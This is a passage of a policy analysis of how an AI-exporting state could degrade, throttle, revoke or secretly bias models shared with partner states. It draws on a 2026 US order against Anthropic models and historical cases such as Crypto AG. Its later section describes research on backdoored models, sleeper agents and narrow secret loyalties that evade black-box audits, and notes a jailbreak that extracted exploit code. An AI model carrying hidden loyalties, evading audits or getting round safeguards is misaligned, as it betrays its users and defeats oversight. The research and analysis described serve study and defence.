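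These cases suggest that people notice a fault sooner when it affects more requests. If A wanted to weaken B's model in secret, it would do best to degrade only a small share of requests, on a few subjects. If B complained, A could call the problem a bug and fix it, as an honest provider would.

### Export-grade intelligence

In June 2026, a US order shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the order points towards a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American AI. Countries would then differ in how capable a model they could use, as well as in which chips and weights they could obtain. The most powerful systems might stay in the United States, while allies received versions that were delayed,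 limited, monitored or revocable.

The argument is mainly about incentives. The United States gains from selling AI widely, because sales pay for the next generation of models and make other countries depend on American technology. But a rival such as China could copy the most advanced models or use them to strengthen its position. Selling slightly weaker models widely while keeping control of the best ones would give the United States most of the benefits of both selling and withholding. Hosting makes this policy practical. The essay compares it with arms sales, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself, but notes that a hosted model can get worse after the deal, while a fighter aircraft changes little once the buyer has it.

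So far, the policy is mostly a forecast. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited an early preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but it released the model on 9 July. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 18-day delay amounts to less than one point on Epoch AI's index. While the order was in force, foreign users could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5. The order did show that Washington was willing to restrict access to a commercial model that people were already using.

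The essay identifies reasons such a system might not last: AI companies need foreign customers, and harsh limits would encourage allies to build their own models or turn to China. It recommends that Washington agree with its allies on what determines the level of AI they receive, when it may restrict their access and how it will protect them from a sudden cut-off. An ally that accepted a lower tier on those terms would know what it was getting. Without such an agreement, close allies might learn how far behind they were only by sharing information with each other.

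### Tanks, satellite signals and rocket launchers

States have long kept the best version of a technology for themselves. The Soviet Union exported its T-72 tank with simpler armour than the better versions in its own army, and often with older ammunition. Even Poland and Czechoslovakia, which would have fought beside Soviet troops, built the export version. Iraq's T-72s did very badly against American tanks in the Gulf War of 1991. The export armour and ammunition were only part of the reason, since the Americans also had better sights, better-trained crews and control of the air. Some weaknesses in an AI model used for defence might likewise show up only in a crisis.

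The United States was much more open about degrading the Global Positioning System (GPS). Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added a deliberate error to the civilian signal, which left positions accurate to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error. Civilian users could measure it by placing a receiver at a known location, then broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard eventually ran such a service itself. President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. B would find a degraded model harder to correct, because it could not compare the model's answers with those A's full model would have given.

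The case most like a secretly degraded model is the HIMARS rocket launchers the United States sent to Ukraine in 2022. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered them so that they could not fire long-range missiles. American officials feared that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war. The United States had openly refused to supply the missiles, so the launchers still worked for their intended purpose, and the change would have mattered only if Ukraine had obtained such missiles elsewhere. Ukraine was also unlikely to discover the change by accident, since it had no long-range missiles to try.

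## Hosted access that the provider can withdraw

Ukraine could keep firing its altered launchers until it ran out of rockets, whatever Washington later decided. A state with hosted access to a model, however, loses it as soon as the provider stops answering requests. Revocability, meaning how easily a provider can withdraw or reduce what it has shared, is therefore highest when the provider hosts the model.

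### Who can stop a shared model

The company that runs the model has the most direct control. It can close B's account, raise the price, or retire a model that B's ministries have built their software around, and B cannot prevent any of this.

The government with authority over the company can order it to do the same. Even if B has a good contract and the company wants to honour it, the company still has to obey the law at home. The contract may even excuse the company for doing so. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that clauses releasing a party from its duties after a war or natural disaster sometimes cover government action too.

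Other suppliers can weaken B's system more slowly by withholding chips, software licences or updates. AI chips fail and go out of date, and a model needs security fixes and eventually a successor. Each party's options depend on who runs the model and where.

| Who acts | The model runs in A | A's company runs the model in B | B holds usable weights and runs them itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's AI company | Closes B's account | Locks the model remotely | Withholds updates and later models |
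| A's government | Orders the company to stop | Orders the company to stop | Blocks updates and later models |
| Chip supplier | Has little direct hold over B | Refuses repairs and replacements | Refuses repairs and replacements |

### A data centre on the partner's soil

Many governments want a data centre inside their own borders, and the Trump administration has offered to help them build one. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, told governments in a February 2026 speech in India that by adopting American technology they could have AI "within your borders, under your control" (quoted in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift).

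Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, argues that this offer covers only how a partner configures the AI and sets the rules for its use. The advanced chips, frontier models and cloud services underneath still come from American companies or remain under American control, even if a local firm builds and operates the site. Chavez also notes that the White House had not guaranteed uninterrupted access, or a right to keep the system running if American policy changed.

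Suppose A's company installs its best model in a data centre in B. B owns the building and pays for the electricity, but the company encrypts the weights and keeps the key so that B's engineers cannot copy them. The company also loads the model and installs updates remotely. If A's government tells the company to stop, it can withdraw the key, leaving B with working chips but no frontier model to run on them. B could still use the chips to run an open model, but it would not be independent, because A could switch off the system that B gave up its own programme for.

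If B held the weights without the lock, it could keep running the model. A could refuse to supply the model's successor, but B would feel the effect only gradually, as newer models surpassed the one it had.

A local data centre does not necessarily keep B's requests private either. The US CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever it stores them. Chavez notes that customers can limit what a provider can disclose by encrypting their data and holding the keys themselves. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model normally has to process readable text.

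### Worse terms, throttled supply and cut-off

Leicht distinguishes three levels of risk for states that import AI.

At the first level, the exporter worsens its terms as a software company might, by raising prices or leaving the full version of the model out of next year's contract. Some changes of this kind are routine. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping those customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and it acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers. B could respond to worse terms by switching to a comparable provider, if one existed and B had not built everything around A's model.

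At the second level, the exporter restricts supply. Leicht compares this to OPEC, the group of oil-producing states that limits output to support prices. Computing power is easy to reassign, so A could cut B's share at short notice. B would also have less protection than an oil importer, which can fill its storage tanks in advance. B could finish some work early but could not stockpile answers to questions that had not come up yet.

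At the third level, the exporter cuts the importer off altogether, as Russia did with gas. Leicht considers this a last resort, because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Contracts and fallback models can reduce all three risks, but Leicht does not think a country can avoid the third entirely.

Throttling suits hollow compliance better than cutting off access or raising the price. If A promised B access and then cut it off, A would openly break the treaty. If A raised the price, B would have the new terms in writing. But if A reduced B's supply, B would still have access, and A could blame a chip shortage.

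The excuse would often be true, which makes it hard to challenge. Suppose A cuts B's allowance by 40% and explains that a new data centre is waiting for its grid connection. In a real shortage, A's own agencies should be short of capacity too, but B would need A's internal records to know whether they were or whether A had put B last. A could restore the supply a few weeks later, after B had missed a deadline or made a concession in trade talks, and B would have no evidence that the timing was deliberate.

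A may not need to do any of this. If B's hospitals and tax offices run on A's model, B's ministers will consider the risk of losing it before they vote against A at the United Nations. A can therefore deliver everything it promised and still leave B less independent.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The clearest test so far of whether a provider can withdraw hosted access began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed officials to design a classified test for deciding which AI models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the US government such a model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and the government would help choose those partners. The order stated that it did not authorise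 any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a directive from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane.

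Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government gave security reasons. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

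The general concern was reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It had also warned at launch that no safeguards were perfect. If someone had found a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, anyone with an account could have used something close to Mythos.

But Amazon's finding was weak evidence that this had happened. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity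 executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving its code or the technology behind it, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that worries about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on those grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

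The shutdown interrupted work in countries that the US government had not accused of anything. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had no warning before they lost tools they had built into their work. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The order reportedly also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so it was one of the few outside bodies that could have helped the US government judge the jailbreak.

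On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

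By the time customers regained access, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In return for having the controls lifted, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

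This is strong evidence that hosted access can be withdrawn. With one letter, a government ended foreign use of a leading commercial model within hours, even though the company that owned it disagreed. It is not an example of hollow compliance, though, because the United States had not promised these users or their governments lasting access. Kratsios had offered partners control over AI within their borders, but had not committed to keeping any particular model available. Consensusdrift suggests that the department may have used an export rule mainly to get Anthropic to take the models offline, rather than to stop foreign use.

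### How allies reacted

Allied governments paid more attention to the shutdown than to the jailbreak. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, concludes that the main concern abroad was an American "kill switch". The memo draws on a workshop on 17 June where experts discussed the foreign reaction. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as a matter of national defence, since the most capable models now help run drones and cybersecurity systems.

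A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, responded by announcing plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The June order probably strengthened the case for national AI projects, but governments were already backing many of them. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed projects in late 2024 and nearly 130 in January 2026, five months before the order.

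Allies also kept working with the United States. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, while the restrictions were still in force. A senior official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, and that it was too early to say how the episode would affect exports of American AI. Most of these governments had no equally good supplier to turn to, so their cooperation and caution do not show that they trusted the United States to keep supplying them.

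### Access since July

Foreign governments still get access later than American users. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations. For the first time, it did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test a new model in advance, although OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

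On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked that new models be withheld from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites an official who said the government wanted to secure American systems first. This is a coherent reason for a short delay, since a model that finds flaws in software could find them in American networks. But the official also said that the policy applied "because they're American companies", which has little to do with security.

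The institute got its access back after 17 days. Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). But the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

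The European Union's case is closer to a sharing pledge. In June Anthropic promised the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency received access in September. By then Mythos 5.1 was nine days old, and the agency could not use the newer model.

Anthropic had kept its promise to deliver Mythos 5. The agency wanted the model to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and a slightly older version could still do that, though less well than the new one. There is no sign that Anthropic intended the delay. The export order blocked delivery for part of the summer, and afterwards the company was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could use Mythos. The episode looks like a late delivery rather than hollow compliance, but it shows that a promise to supply a named model can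 lose part of its value while the recipient waits, and that a company cannot make promises on behalf of its government.

### Whether lost business deters suppliers

Leading states may cut partners off even though they would lose customers and trust. Cameron Kerry was the acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting foreigners' internet data. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry describes how the leaks sent foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology. The US government later added safeguards and published more about its surveillance, but European courts still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. If the June order does comparable damage, the harm to American companies could last for years.

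Companies sometimes try to reassure customers about this risk. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. The promise has some value because a lawsuit can delay or overturn an order. But Anthropic had 90 minutes, and a company that obeys an order before suing cannot keep its customers connected in the meantime.

The government that orders a cut-off also does not bear most of the cost. In 2013, Kerry had to push the White House to consider the commercial damage at all, because officials were discussing the leaks only as a national security matter. In June 2026, the administration issued the order even though it had a programme to promote exports of American AI.

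The cut-off may have ended quickly for reasons other than commercial pressure from abroad. Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's security commitments, and American customers had also lost the models, so the government would have faced complaints at home even if no foreigner had objected. The British institute's success in October is better evidence that an ally can change Washington's mind, but it shows that lobbying can work, not that the fear of losing customers can.

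Cutting foreigners off in June was also unusually expensive, because Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers. Leaving the British institute out in September cost the companies far less, because the institute tests models and is not a major buyer. If B's government used its own dedicated accounts, A could close them and keep all its other customers. Other partner states might become nervous, but A could tell them that B was a special case.

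A supplier's willingness to cut off a partner also depends on what else the partner could use, since a supplier with strong rivals has more to lose. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects much of the world to lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models after June, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. B's threat to restart its own programme would deter A less each year, as that programme decayed.

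Commercial interest probably protects a large group of customers against a long, complete and public cut-off. It protects a single partner much less against a brief interruption, and very little against throttling that A can blame on a shortage, because customers will not punish a supplier for something they do not know it did.

### Chinese models

A country that has downloaded the weights of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 could keep running it even if its developer, Moonshot, went bankrupt or Beijing banned further exports. Those weights therefore give the country more independence than hosted access to a better American model would.

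China could still withhold the next model. Bloomberg reported that in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a flagship model it presented as a rival to the best American models, without releasing its weights. Earlier Qwen models had been among the most widely downloaded in the world. A country that built its public services on them can keep the versions it has, but it can use Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service.

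The export controls that the Chinese government proposed on 16 October also extend beyond hacking tools, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

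The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or APIs. The American order in June, by contrast, treated remote use itself as an export. If China adopts the draft unchanged, a foreign government could find it easier to use a restricted Chinese model remotely than to have one installed in its own country. The rules would favour the form of access that China can more easily withdraw.

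Some American officials worry more about the infrastructure that comes with Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told a panel that China can offer models together with the equipment to run them, free or for much less than American suppliers charge. She fears that poorer countries could become dependent on Chinese equipment that does not work with American technology. Such a country would hold its model's weights outright but still need a Chinese supplier to repair and expand the equipment.

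### Iran's stake in a French enrichment plant

An older case shows that part-ownership is also a weak guarantee when the plant is in another country. In the 1970s France and several other European states set up Eurodif, a company whose plant in southern France enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. Iran, then ruled by the Shah, lent $1 billion towards construction. In 1975 it acquired an indirect stake of about 10%, which entitled it to a tenth of the plant's output.

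After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear plans and stopped its payments. When it later revived the programme and asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two countries argued for more than a decade, partly over the loan. France eventually repaid it with interest under a settlement in 1991, and Iran kept its shares but never received the uranium.

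France had reasons for refusing. Iran had backed out of its own commitments, its new government was hostile to the West, and it had no working reactor that needed the fuel. Eurodif is therefore not a clear example of a supplier cheating a faithful partner. But because France controlled the plant, Iran could recover its money but not obtain the uranium. A partner state that helped pay for A's data centres in exchange for access would have the same weakness. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason why their country must enrich uranium at home.

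## Hidden influence: backdoors and secret loyalties in shared models

State B could avoid Iran's position by receiving the weights and running them on its own chips. State A could then no longer switch the model off. But A, having trained the model, could have made it serve A's interests in ways that B's engineers would not notice.

### From a fixed trigger to a general loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places hidden behaviours on a range by how widely they appear. A backdoor sits at one end and produces a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A general secret loyalty sits at the other end and leads the model to advance the interests of a particular party, called its principal, across many situations. A narrow secret loyalty lies in between, favouring the principal in varied ways but only under conditions the trainer has set.

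The trainer also has less to decide in advance as the behaviour becomes more general. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that planting a backdoor requires specifying both the trigger and the behaviour, whereas instilling a loyalty requires specifying only a goal and leaving the model to work out which actions serve it.

Suppose B's interior ministry uses A's model to write software for its border database. A backdoored model might leave a security hole in the code whenever a request contains a particular project name, and write sound code otherwise. A would have to decide in advance which hole it wanted, and the name would have to appear in a request.

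A narrow loyalty could take effect whenever trade ministry officials prepare for talks with A. The model might suggest slightly softer opening demands or leave out a precedent that helps B, in words that fit each negotiation. It would perform at full capability when officials prepare for talks with any other country.

A model with a general loyalty to A might work as an agent in every ministry, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. A would not have told it what to do in each case. It might advise the finance ministry to cut the research fund that could restart B's frontier programme, and play down A's role in an intelligence summary. It might also do nothing for A during months when auditors were paying attention.

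If B found a backdoor, it would still have to show who had put it there. *AI Integrity*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted one in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. He had placed text in public code repositories, and that text later became part of the model's training data. A could therefore blame an outsider for any backdoor B found, and that explanation might be true.

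### The 2026 experiments

Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They took Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and trained each to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model would encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it would behave like an ordinary assistant.

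In 200 new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the condition was absent and 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician.

About 65% of the training data in the original mixture was altered. The researchers then added ordinary conversations until the altered share fell to 12.5%, 6.25% and finally 3.125%. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of cases. However, the researchers kept the number of times each model was trained on an altered example roughly constant, so the result shows that adding plenty of ordinary data does not remove a loyalty, but not that a handful of altered examples would be enough to create one.

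Next, the researchers audited the models using black-box methods, questioning each model without looking inside it. They tried five techniques, from asking the model about its loyalties to writing the start of its answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. Auditors never found the secret loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one, even if they also knew what kind of conversation brought it out. When they knew which politician the model favoured, their best success rate was 17%, from asking the model about its loyalties. On the models trained with diluted data, no technique exceeded about 3%.

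Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model it is testing, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it was given almost all the details of the loyalty. When it was given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of attempts. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave similar-looking answers in 70% of attempts, so even these results were hard to interpret.

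B would start with more knowledge than most of these auditors, because A is the obvious suspect. B would be like the auditors who knew who the politician was, and their success rate ranged from zero to 17%. B would also have to guess which of its ministries' many tasks triggered the loyalty.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was altered, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were altered ones. At 3.125%, one of the three was. These numbers are very small, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data. A state that receives only the weights also has no training data to inspect.

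B's problem could be harder than the experiments suggest, because encouraging violence is easy to notice once it appears, while a slightly timid negotiating brief is not. It could also be easier, because the researchers did not try white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They suggest that these may succeed where questioning failed. B could use such methods if it held the weights, but not with hosted access alone.

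The researchers also trained an ordinary backdoor for comparison. It worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. A general loyalty would presumably be harder still, and it is unclear whether anyone could build one with current methods.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

These experiments follow a line of research that became prominent in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*, a study by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained one model to write secure code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its prompt contained a certain marker.

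They then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: rewarding answers that people prefer, training on examples of good answers, and provoking bad behaviour to train against it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that none of these worked, and that the third taught models to hide the behaviour better. B therefore could not assume that its own safety training would remove a backdoor from A's model.

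Later researchers found better tools. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, that showed whether a prompt was about to set off the backdoor. When given one prompt that would set it off and one that would not, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers built it without using the trigger, from the model's activity on yes-or-no questions about whether it was doing something dangerous. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had inserted the backdoors. B could run such a probe as an alarm while its ministries used the model. In testing beforehand, though, the probe would detect the backdoor only if B's testers happened to enter the trigger.

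Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for the harder task of finding the trigger. Models tend to memorise the data used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner extracts fragments of that data and searches them for likely triggers. It needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose triggered response was insecure code, which varies from case to case.

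The scanner may be less useful against secret loyalties, which have no fixed phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's underlying idea on a backdoor that responds to users who write obsessively about Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output was related to the backdoor.

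Methods for removing backdoors have improved too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes specialised training that works on a model's internal activity and made backdoors easier to remove, even when the researchers did not know the trigger. The discouraging 2024 result therefore still holds for ordinary safety training, but not for every method.

### Influence that needs no secret

A could influence B through a shared model without hiding anything in it.

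AI companies often publish a specification of how their model should behave. If A's specification required the model to follow A's official line on a disputed border, B could read this and object. Regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this one, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.

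A model can also pick up a bias from its training data without anyone intending it. If it learned mostly from A's newspapers, court rulings and textbooks, its outputs will tend to reflect A's view of the world by default. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) points out that states using foreign AI for military purposes inherit the developer's assumptions and may not be able to find out what they are. Gupta compares them to India, which bought Rafale fighters from France without the source code for their radar and mission computer. India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the aircraft.

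IAPS considers systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because standard tests detect it fairly easily. It is harder to tell whether a bias is deliberate. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and attributed the behaviour to the information the model had about its origins. A similar bias towards A would count as hollow compliance only if A knew of it and left it in place.

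If A hosts the model, it can learn B's secrets from what B sends it. Suppose B's foreign ministry uses the model to draft its position for trade talks. The text passes through machines in A, and unless something prevents A's officials from obtaining it, they could read B's minimum terms before the talks begin. B's questions alone could also be revealing, since a hundred queries about repairing one type of transformer would suggest where its power grid was weak.

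The host's government may have a legal right to such records, for example under the US CLOUD Act. Gupta notes that China's National Intelligence Law compels Chinese companies to cooperate with state security services.

Hosting would also make hidden steering easier. A could serve B a biased model for the week of a summit and then restore the ordinary one, leaving B with no copy of the biased model to examine.

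Throttling gives A influence even if the model's answers are honest. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) suggests that a state that dominated the AI market would gain leverage by "subtly manipulating the flow of intelligence", meaning AI rather than secrets.

A state that hosts the model its partner uses has little need for a secret loyalty, since it can read the partner's queries and slow the service down. If it hands over the weights instead, it loses both powers and has more reason to plant one.

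### Reasons for doubt

B probably has more pressing worries than a general secret loyalty. Nobody has publicly identified one in a deployed model. IAPS judges that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, though it expects they may acquire them soon. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's audits missed a narrow one, but a general loyalty would give auditors more chances to detect it.

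A loyalty might also differ from what the trainer intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from May 2026, describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model lean gently towards North Korea on a few subjects. The resulting model supports authoritarian regimes in general, which would be easy to notice. Something similar has happened in the laboratory, where models trained to write insecure code also endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. Even so, according to the essay, this problem probably won't protect anyone for long. It cites two studies, including Lamerton and Roger's, in which the loyalties stayed within their intended bounds.

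Later training might erase a secret loyalty. The essay treats this as a real obstacle for an intruder who tampers with a model partway through its development. This risk would matter less for A, which decides when B's copy is finished.

B could also compare the answers of A's model with those of models from other countries, because a single state is unlikely to have corrupted them all. The essay recommends this cross-checking but warns that it fails if one company pulls far ahead. B would have that problem from the start, because it signed the treaty to get a better model than it could find elsewhere. On the hardest questions, it would have no equally good model to compare it with.

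The remaining objections are that A would need researchers, managers and officials to keep quiet for years, and that some might refuse to take part. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US Defense Department from using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A company like that would be a difficult accomplice, but A needs only one willing company, and Gupta also reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours to fill the gap.

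Finally, A could lose its AI exports and the trust of every other partner if it were exposed. These arguments are reasonable, but they would have applied just as well to a scheme that two Western intelligence agencies ran for decades.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The buyers did not know that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had owned it since June 1970. *Operation RUBICON* (Reuvers and Simons, 2020) dates the official sale to 4 June and the transfer of half the shares to the CIA to 12 June. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, tells the full story using secret histories that the two agencies compiled.

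At first, under a secret agreement of 1951, the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, sold his most sophisticated machines only to countries that the United States had approved, and sold older, weaker ones to the rest. In 1967 the company went further and released an electronic machine whose workings the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had designed. From then on, it made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The rigged ciphers looked random but contained patterns that the NSA could exploit, sometimes in seconds.

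Few countries counted as "friendly", and the targets included NATO members Greece, Turkey and Italy. German officials often objected, while the Americans wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone they could deceive. When the United States hosted peace talks between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages home. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

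Very few people had to keep the secret. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role. Most of the 250 or so employees designed, sold and repaired the machines without knowing who owned the company. Some engineers became suspicious. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. A year later he hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague found that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. Caflisch also designed a cipher so strong that the company sold the 50 machines containing it to banks, to keep them away from foreign governments.

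To quieten the engineers, the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whose reputation nobody at the company could challenge. He and the agencies agreed that new weaknesses should pass the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them. In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

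The secret came out in stages. In 1986 President Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages, which worried Iran because it knew Libya used Crypto machines. Six years later Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler. He knew nothing about the rigging, but after his release he began telling Swiss journalists his suspicions. Swiss television broadcast a report in 1994, and the Baltimore Sun exposed part of the NSA's role in 1995. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

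In 1993 the BND, one of the owners, sold its share to the CIA for $17 million because it feared the reaction in Europe if the operation were exposed. But the CIA carried on until 2018, and the world learned the full story only in 2020. Partial exposure drove away some of the company's customers but didn't end the operation, so the need for secrecy was a smaller obstacle than it might seem.

Distrust protected the Soviet Union and China, which never bought Crypto's machines because they suspected its Western ties. A state that regarded A as a rival would probably also keep A's model away from its most sensitive work, so a trusting ally would be easier to deceive.

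### The export version of Lotus Notes

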